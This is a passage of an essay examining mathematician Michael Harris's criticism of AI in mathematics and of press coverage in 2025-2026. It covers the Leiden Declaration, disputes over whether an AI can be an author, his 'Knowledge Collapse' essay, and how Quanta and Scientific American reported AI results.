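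The AFP story probably did more than the Times interview to spread Harris's words. Mind Matters repeated the quotation from a copy of the story on the science site Phys.org. But the declaration's own line, "Don't believe the hype", spread most widely. Several outlets used it in headlines, including Futurism, in Tangermann's *Over 150 Mathematicians Warn Governments Not to “Believe the Hype” About AI*. The line is still sound as advice to consult experts, but readers who took the headline to mean that AI was not very good at mathematics were badly misinformed, as the autumn's results showed.

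AFP also quoted Harris on Terence Tao, who had just appeared in an OpenAI video. Harris called Tao very generous but said it was "not healthy" to keep turning to the same person as the voice of mathematics. Journalists who wanted a skeptic had likewise kept turning to Harris, but in June they had more choice. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* quoted Portegies and Ochigame but not Harris, as did Gizmodo. In HUN-REN's *Researchers Unite to Promote Responsible Use of AI*, Bryna Kra, another co-author and a former president of the American Mathematical Society, called the declaration "a wake-up call".

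### Who signed, and what they signed

More than 130 people had signed the declaration when it came out. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, a column for Columbia's news site, Harris (2026) reported more than 2,100 signatures by June 11. The count passed 3,300 by about the end of July, and the declaration's website showed 4,445 by autumn, so nearly half of those signatories had signed within nine days of its release. Sorger (2026), secretary general of the International Mathematical Union, told members that the Union had endorsed the text. A Nature editorial on June 18 endorsed it "wholeheartedly", according to the Leiden Declaration's *News* page. Tao also endorsed it and presented it in his public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July.

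These numbers are only a rough measure of support for the text. Sorger said he did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence, and Harris thought it more realistic that signers agreed with most of it. The numbers are very weak evidence of support for Harris's other opinions, which differ greatly from the declaration on formal proof. The declaration encourages authors to provide formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate", and suggests that societies might sometimes insist on formal verification of results obtained by automated techniques. The Mathlib Initiative endorsed the declaration, and Buzzard, Harris's opponent in Paris, called it "a well-thought-through response".

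Two months later, Harris wrote in *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, on Silicon Reckoner, that formalizing mathematical research is "(almost always) stultifying and a waste of time". He had considered stipulating that nobody may formalize his future articles. When he mentioned this in Philadelphia to Thomas Hales, who had formalized his own proof of the Kepler conjecture, Hales called the idea irresponsible and spoke of collapsing bridges and crashing planes. Hales later explained that he had not meant the bridges and planes literally and pointed to disastrous software bugs. Harris replied that he fully accepts formal checking for software but expects formalized mathematics to end up serving autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, a forecast that is not part of the declaration.

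Harris also noted that, as of July 31, no signer had listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon as an affiliation, and concluded that the industry was hostile. That conclusion was hasty, because employees may have many reasons to avoid signing a public statement about their employer, and several people from the start-up AxiomMath had signed.

### Too little about the benefits?

Some critics thought the declaration did not go far enough. Others argued that AI would become an integral part of science and that mathematicians should embrace the opportunities, according to Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration sparks global debate on the future of mathematics and AI*. The second group has a point, because the declaration describes five threats in detail and no benefits, although it mentions enthusiasm for AI's "potential to yield new discoveries" in the preamble and urges colleagues to stay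 informed.

Harris's closest answer was his earlier remark to the Times that companies were already generating plenty of enthusiasm. This is a reasonable explanation for the emphasis, since a warning need not repeat the advertising, but it does not help a mathematician decide when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Portegies answered more directly, telling Cursor that AI's progress on mathematical problems was "incredibly interesting", but that it had much more difficulty with other tasks, such as developing new theories. Solving a problem is different from building a theory, but after the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results, the benefits that the declaration left out look much larger than they did in June.

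### Can an AI be an author?

The most serious dispute was over one recommendation, "Affirm the humanity of authorship". It says that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems".

Gowers had attended the Leiden workshop but did not sign the declaration. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he wrote that he was very glad the text existed and agreed with most of it, but that parts were more confident than he was. He imagined an AI that reads the literature, solves problems it finds there, and formalizes its own solutions, leaving "nothing for a human to take credit for or responsibility for". He suggested that people might get used to theorems that belong to nobody, as they have to stars that are not named after astronomers. The unit distance solution was already an example, since nobody had credited it to a human, and he thought nobody should.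 If one person got a model to solve an important problem in one attempt and another worked out how to explain the solution, Gowers would give the second most of the credit.

Gowers mainly feared that people would stop putting in the years it takes to become an expert, leaving a vast literature that no human community understood. Harris's view is similar, but they disagree about whether owning results helps to protect the culture of expertise. Gowers thinks mathematicians may need to care less about ownership to save the rest of that culture.

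Harris answered in the August post, where he reported that Hales objected to the recommendation on the same grounds. He called the dispute political, meaning that it concerns how people want to organize their common life, and said that deductions from axioms could not settle it. Authorship is a social convention with a history. In particle physics, one collaboration decided in 1988 that all its physicists would be authors of its physics papers, and another later required twelve hours of work a week.

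Harris's own rule is that an author must intend to be one. If a pile of blocks fell and happened to spell out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the blocks would not be its author. To discuss responsibility, he used the example of the Bhopal disaster, in which poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide tank. Nobody suggested that the tank was to blame during the decades that courts spent on the question.

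Harris is right that knowing who or what found a proof does not settle whose name goes on the paper. But this supports his opponents' rule as much as his own. He calls the choice political, but he still needs reasons for making it his way, and intention is a weak one. He doesn't say how to tell whether an AI agent has intentions. He also misses Gowers's point with his example of the blocks. Harris attributes to him the view that AI should be able to count as an author, whereas Gowers's post mostly argues that some results may have no author at all. The proof spelled out by the blocks would be one of them.

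The question arose in practice at almost the same time, when OpenAI released ten new results. The company said that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would be a misrepresentation, though its staff took responsibility for the proofs' correctness. In Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, Harris replied that the Association for Computing Machinery, a major publisher of computer science, accepts only identifiable humans as authors, so OpenAI would have to name some to publish there. But the same policy requires authors to have made a substantial intellectual contribution. If the model supplied all the mathematics, as in Gowers's case, it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI would qualify.

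A reader of that post defended the human-only rule better than Harris had. The reader argued that credit should go to whoever takes the blame, and that blaming software is pointless because it makes no difference to the software. This is a good reason to require a responsible human for every paper, but a weaker reason to credit that human with ideas they did not have. Another reader proposed listing the AI as a co-author while a human answers for its work.

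Alon and colleagues had already found a workable way to describe such a result, writing that the unit distance theorem "is due to an internal model at OpenAI" and that its argument relies crucially on ideas traceable to named mathematicians. Their description supports the declaration's claim that AI does not replace the human labor behind a result, but it also credits an automated system, which the declaration says nobody should do. So Gowers and Hales are right that the recommendation is too broad as written, though neither this case nor their arguments show that an AI should be listed as an author.

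Careful citation may not protect human credit for long. Bachman pointed out in *The Leiden Declaration* that mathematicians normally cite only the work they use directly. Once AI proofs build mainly on other AI proofs, the people whose ideas they originally came from will no longer appear in the references, even if every citation is correct.

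## Harris as a critic of the coverage, 2025 and 2026

Harris has also written about the reporters who quote him. On May 14, 2025, Harris (2025) published a Silicon Reckoner post titled "Quanta disappoints yet again", subtitled "But you can complain!" He was probably criticizing Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025), a long feature published two weeks earlier.

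Harris does not appear in that feature. Andrew Granville and the Fields medalist Akshay Venkatesh express the worries in it. Granville says that his understanding comes from "getting your hands dirty", and Venkatesh warns that handing over even the boring parts of proofs would drastically change what mathematicians do. Much of the article is about what mathematics is for, which is Harris's subject, but nobody in it discusses who will own the machines. A DeepMind researcher compares mathematics to high fashion, and a mathematician who had left for OpenAI passes on a colleague's prediction that mathematicians will become like concert pianists. Rodrigo Ochigame, who a year later criticized the companies' secrecy as a co-author of the Leiden Declaration, comments only on the "undisciplined, experimental, bootstrapping" character of the new research.

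### The complaint

By June 2026 Harris was complaining about the press in general. In his column for Columbia, Harris wrote that industry PR amplified claims about AI and that mass media and "some scientific publications" repeated them uncritically. He said more in an essay for Boston Review that month and in two Silicon Reckoner posts, *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics* (2026) from mid-June and *News, rumors, gossip* (2026) from August. He never set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from these texts, it goes roughly like this:

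1. The claims come from companies that gain by them. A lab announces a result through its publicity department, at a time when it needs investors.
2. Reporters ask "mathematical superstars" to comment on the announcement. They may dispute some of the company's points, but most say on the record that AI will transform mathematics for the better.
3. The resulting story omits the data centers and the power they use, the failed attempts and human help behind a success, the trade secrets, and the companies' links to the military.
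4. With all that missing, nobody in the story seems to be deciding anything, and mathematics looks like "the next domino to fall" on the way to artificial general intelligence.

As a remedy, Harris proposes five questions for anyone who predicts a superhuman mathematics machine: who will make it, who will run it, where it will stand, what will supply its electricity, and what it is all for.

These are good questions for a reporter, but Harris relies on them too much. In August he applied them to slides by Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who had spoken at a meeting OpenAI held for mathematicians. The meeting's premise was that AI will become "robustly superhuman" at mathematics, and Litt imagined how mathematical progress might stall anyway. Harris told his readers that they could "safely ignore the scenario" if it answered neither his five questions nor two other lists of concerns.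 That doesn't follow, because Litt could be right about what happens to mathematics without knowing who pays for the electricity.

Harris also makes his broadest charge in the August post, that the "overwhelming majority" of news coverage was "strictly aligned with industry messaging" and that dissenting mathematicians had received a public platform only since the declaration. His own earlier press coverage contradicts the claim about dissenters. Quanta gave him the last word in 2020, and Scientific American and the New York Times had presented his objections by 2023, though he was often the only mathematician making them.

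### The unit distance announcement and the word "fear"

Harris's main example was OpenAI's unit distance result. In Boston Review he called it arguably less interesting than a theorem in algebraic geometry that Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system, had proved in March. He wrote that the media had treated OpenAI's result as a "world-historical breakthrough" because Erdős's name works like a brand and because OpenAI was publicizing itself loudly before a stock offering. In the June post he added that the nine mathematicians who wrote the companion paper had "unaccountably missed the opportunity" to address the public's concerns about AI.

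The comparison with Aletheia partly undermines his explanation. Google can afford as much publicity as OpenAI, so publicity alone can't account for the difference in coverage. A question about dots in a plane is also much easier to explain in a newspaper than a theorem in algebraic geometry, and several mathematicians who checked OpenAI's proof thought highly of it.

He had a better case about how the announcement affected coverage of the declaration. According to the June post, the authors had discussed the release date for more than a month before choosing June 2, and none of them knew what OpenAI was planning. The drafting had begun the previous September. But nearly all the news stories they collected, in ten languages, mentioned the Erdős result, and most of those led with it, so a casual reader would think the declaration was a response to it.

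Harris also objected to reporters' descriptions of the authors' mood. Science called the declaration a "public cry for help", and a host of the Times podcast Hard Fork called it "a very worried document". Harris recognized outrage, disgust and indignation in at least some of the authors, and said that calling it fear insulted them and was "a way of neutralizing the Declaration's impact". The podcast's guest, Kevin Hartnett, who had written a book on the history of Lean, said that a "massive exogenous force" was shaking a community that had governed itself for centuries. Harris used the phrase as his title and identified the force as the industry's money. His example was SpaceX, whose market value had just risen 19 percent in a day.

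Reporters had some basis for writing about fear, though. Only days before, Harris himself had written in the Columbia column that mathematicians were watching AI with "fascination as well as foreboding". In August he described a doctoral student's essay, *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, about a spiritual crisis brought on by AI's counterexamples. It had received nearly 1,300 likes in a few weeks. But he had a point about the effect of the word. Describing mathematicians as frightened invites sympathy, but a reporter who describes them as angry has to explain what they are accusing the companies of, and can then check it.

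Harris gave October 1994 as an example of real panic. After a lecture by the physicist Edward Witten, mathematicians raced to redo ten years of work in three weeks. Some of the younger ones feared for their careers, but the field recovered. The precedent is an odd choice for Harris because Witten had given everyone an equation they could use that same night, while the models of 2026 belong to companies, and Harris objects to that ownership.

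### *Knowledge Collapse*

Harris's Boston Review essay, *Knowledge Collapse*, appeared about a week after the declaration and let him address general readers at length, without a reporter choosing the quotations. The title comes from a paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues. In their model, reliance on AI agents can destroy all human knowledge in the long run. Harris thought a more immediate risk was that plausible machine-written papers would overwhelm peer review.

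He begins with two Belgian mathematicians. Stefaan Vaes told his queen that mathematicians do mathematics because they like it, and Pierre Deligne said he chose the career on learning that one could earn a living by playing. Harris calls such research a rare surviving case of "unalienated labor", work that still belongs to the person who does it. He then presents an argument that, he says, has been circulating among mathematicians in several versions:

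1. People said that an AI could never solve the board game Go.
2. But AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, solved Go.
3. Go is a game.
4. Mathematics is also a game.
5. Therefore, AI will "solve" mathematics.

Harris divides the mathematicians who take AI seriously into "boomers and doomers". The boomers look forward to a renaissance, and the National Science Foundation and various start-ups encourage them. The doomers expect machines to push human mathematicians out altogether. (In other writing about AI, "doomer" usually means someone who expects AI to kill everyone.) He writes that most mathematicians are neither and carry on as usual.

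Harris rewrites the argument in symbols to find the flaw, with Γ for the set of games, G for Go and M for mathematics. Some AI solves G, and both G and M belong to Γ. Nothing follows about M, because the argument has no premise that whatever is true of one member of Γ is true of the others. The symbols make this easy to see, since M could just as well stand for "monkey". Harris also doubts line 4.

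He is right that the argument is invalid, but a second gap is hard to see because he uses the same letter, S, for "solves" in lines 2 and 5. AlphaZero plays Go better than people do, but it has not solved Go in the mathematical sense, which would mean working out what happens under perfect play. If "solve" means only "do better than people", the conclusion is that machines will outperform mathematicians, which leaves open whether mathematics would be finished.

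But hardly anyone who makes such forecasts relies on deduction. Line 1 is logically unnecessary, yet it is the most persuasive line because it appeals to experience, reminding the reader that people who said "never" have been wrong before. Harris replies that extrapolation "is not a valid logical move", but that is true of every forecast, including the good ones. He writes that mathematicians who imagine the point of no return often think of an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge released one on November 20, found with Claude and checked in Lean.

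The essay's argument about ownership has held up better. Harris argues that proofs, diagrams and definitions are tokens of understanding and count as mathematics only if everyone can share them, so "Mathematics only makes sense as a gift economy." The industry wants the reasoning but has no commercial use for the understanding. In January a company called Handshake AI wrote to his department, offering $185 to $400 an hour for about ten hours a week of helping to train a model. Harris compared this with piecework on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which has paid people less than $2 an hour. The mathematicians would earn at least a hundred times as much, but in both cases the firm that orders the work owns all of it, and Harris presumed that the experts would never learn which firm that was.

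Harris's criticism does not depend on how good the models are, so the autumn's results do not refute it. But it applies better to the models than to the theorems. Anyone could study OpenAI's unit distance proof once it was released, but the model that found it stayed private.

Harris pointed to small projects outside the commercial system, including one that ran a hundred-line learning algorithm on a laptop, as evidence that mathematicians still have a choice. He did not conclude that they should give up computers. He called the declaration "an expression of optimism", which is hard to reconcile with the disgust and indignation he found in it a few days later.

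### An earlier charge against Quanta

Josef Urban, whose Prague group built some of the systems in Quanta's 2020 feature, had complained about the magazine long before. He sent it a four-page rebuttal in 2020, and in December 2021 he called it "quite gullible" in the mailing-list thread about the feature, to which Urquhart had also contributed. He said Quanta was willing to print a story every year about AI finally making breakthroughs in mathematics, and that it was accepting hype from the companies' well-organized PR departments.

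Timothy Chow defended Quanta in the same thread. The article had quoted Urban saying that the systems could not yet prove the more interesting conjectures, as well as other skeptics, of whom Harris was the most prominent. Chow wrote that if Quanta were harder on the hype, people could accuse it of uncritically accepting the skeptics' "anti-hype". Urban answered that the magazine had been about to publish some "grossly" incorrect statements about deep learning.

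Urban's complaint carries some weight because he builds AI provers and has no reason to disparage the field, though the companies were also his competitors. It supports Harris's view of how company claims reach the press. But Urban worried mainly that reporters got the technology wrong, and an article could satisfy him completely without covering money.

Quanta describes itself as "editorially independent" and supported by the Simons Foundation, for instance above *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?*, an October 2026 essay on mathematicians' grief and anger. That does little to answer either man, because neither accused the magazine of taking orders. An independent reporter can still depend on company announcements to know what is new. Konstantin Kakaes gave a better answer when he introduced the magazine's weekly dispatch on AI in September 2026. He wrote that after 25 years in journalism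 he was used to hype from the tech industry, and that when he began reporting a feature in the autumn of 2025 he expected AI's effect on mathematics to be limited, but what he found changed his mind.

### What the features of 2026 contain

Quanta Magazine's April 2026 feature, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, does not quote Harris either. Venkatesh is again the main cautious voice. Harris's charge that coverage leaves out failures does not fit this article, which reports that a team tried DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, improved on the best known solution in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Terence Tao speaks of "a big sea of unreported failures" and Joel David Hamkins of an "ocean of slop" in the journals. If anything, the article was too cautious, since Tao also said, five months before the Navier–Stokes result, that AI was "nowhere near the Mount Everests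 of math".

Harris has a better case on ownership. The feature notes that mathematicians are leaving for AI companies and that AlphaEvolve is not open to the public, but it does not discuss what this means for the field. It also does not mention the cost of the computing or the companies' military work.

The Quanta article also covers First Proof, a challenge that Harris described in *Knowledge Collapse*. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set ten research problems for AI models. According to Quanta, the models solved more than half "with varying levels of autonomy", and this was arguably the moment they finished graduate school. Harris reported that the organizers had criticized OpenAI and DeepMind for a lack of transparency, and that DeepMind's entry had broken the rules by involving "undisclosed human guidance". Readers need to know about that guidance to judge the comparison with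 a graduate student, and "varying levels of autonomy" hardly conveys it.

The coverage was quite different by September, when Scientific American quoted Harris at length in *The summer AI ate math*. Speaking on a walk to an organ recital in Philadelphia, where he grew up, he said that mathematicians should act collectively, as screenwriters and graphic artists have, to keep AI out wherever possible. He said that mathematics "is about human flourishing" and called it a problem for capitalist society that someone can work for a living and like it.

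Harris was no longer the only critic. Naomi Sweeting of MIT said companies were using her field as "fodder for press releases" and that AI was exposing a class divide between people at the top and those with less secure jobs. Emily Riehl noticed that access to the best models went mainly to well-connected mathematicians, mostly men. Srikanth Iyengar said of the companies, "They only care about money." The article also described Max Weinreich's case for "total opposition" to AI in mathematics and a post by Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student, on the moral obligation to avoid working with the companies.

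Scientific American even states as fact, without a source, Harris's claim that the industry sees conquering mathematics as the way to persuade investors that superintelligence is coming. Chow described this danger in 2021. Some of the evidence against the claim appears under Harris's own August post, where a commenter who writes as an insider at Google called it a misconception that the labs want to solve mathematics as a marketing gimmick. An insider has reasons to say so, but has also seen more of the labs than Harris or the magazine's readers have.

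Other people raised the same theme elsewhere. Allison (2026), in *As mathematicians grapple with AI, divisions are multiplying*, a Coda Story feature from the end of August, described Gowers's view that people will struggle to compete with AI as "a marketing coup for the likes of OpenAI". In the same article, Joshua Grochow, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, said the companies' sales pitch is that they have solved the hardest thing there is and can therefore solve everything. He added that the models really do produce new mathematics and that "you can't say it's all BS". In September, Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, reported that the Fields medalists' letter described a "severe misalignment" between the tech industry and their field.

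None of these articles credits Harris with the change. He credited the Leiden Declaration with giving dissenters a platform, but the same August post says that one of Chu's posts and the *Dark Night* essay were reactions to new AI results. Sweeting told Scientific American that many mathematicians had held critical views for some time but discussed them only in private. Students and senior colleagues at a conference in Utah told Harris that they read his newsletter regularly, so he had readers in the profession, but that does not show that he changed what reporters wrote.

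Some of the new coverage has moved away from his concerns. Luckhurst's (2026) article for Times Higher Education, *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, covers a Royal Society meeting in London on October 29 that drew about 300 people in person and another 700 online. The article opens with a letter in which 42 of the society's fellows and foreign members, concerned for "humanity and civilisation", asked the society to declare an AI "emergency" after AI executives had put the chance of human extinction within a decade at 10 percent. Harris had made fun of this kind of talk in June, in a post on the "exogenous force". The post begins with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reading *Goldilocks and the Three Bears* to someone's children and explaining that Mama Bear's soft bed stands for weak regulation, which will lead to human extinction.
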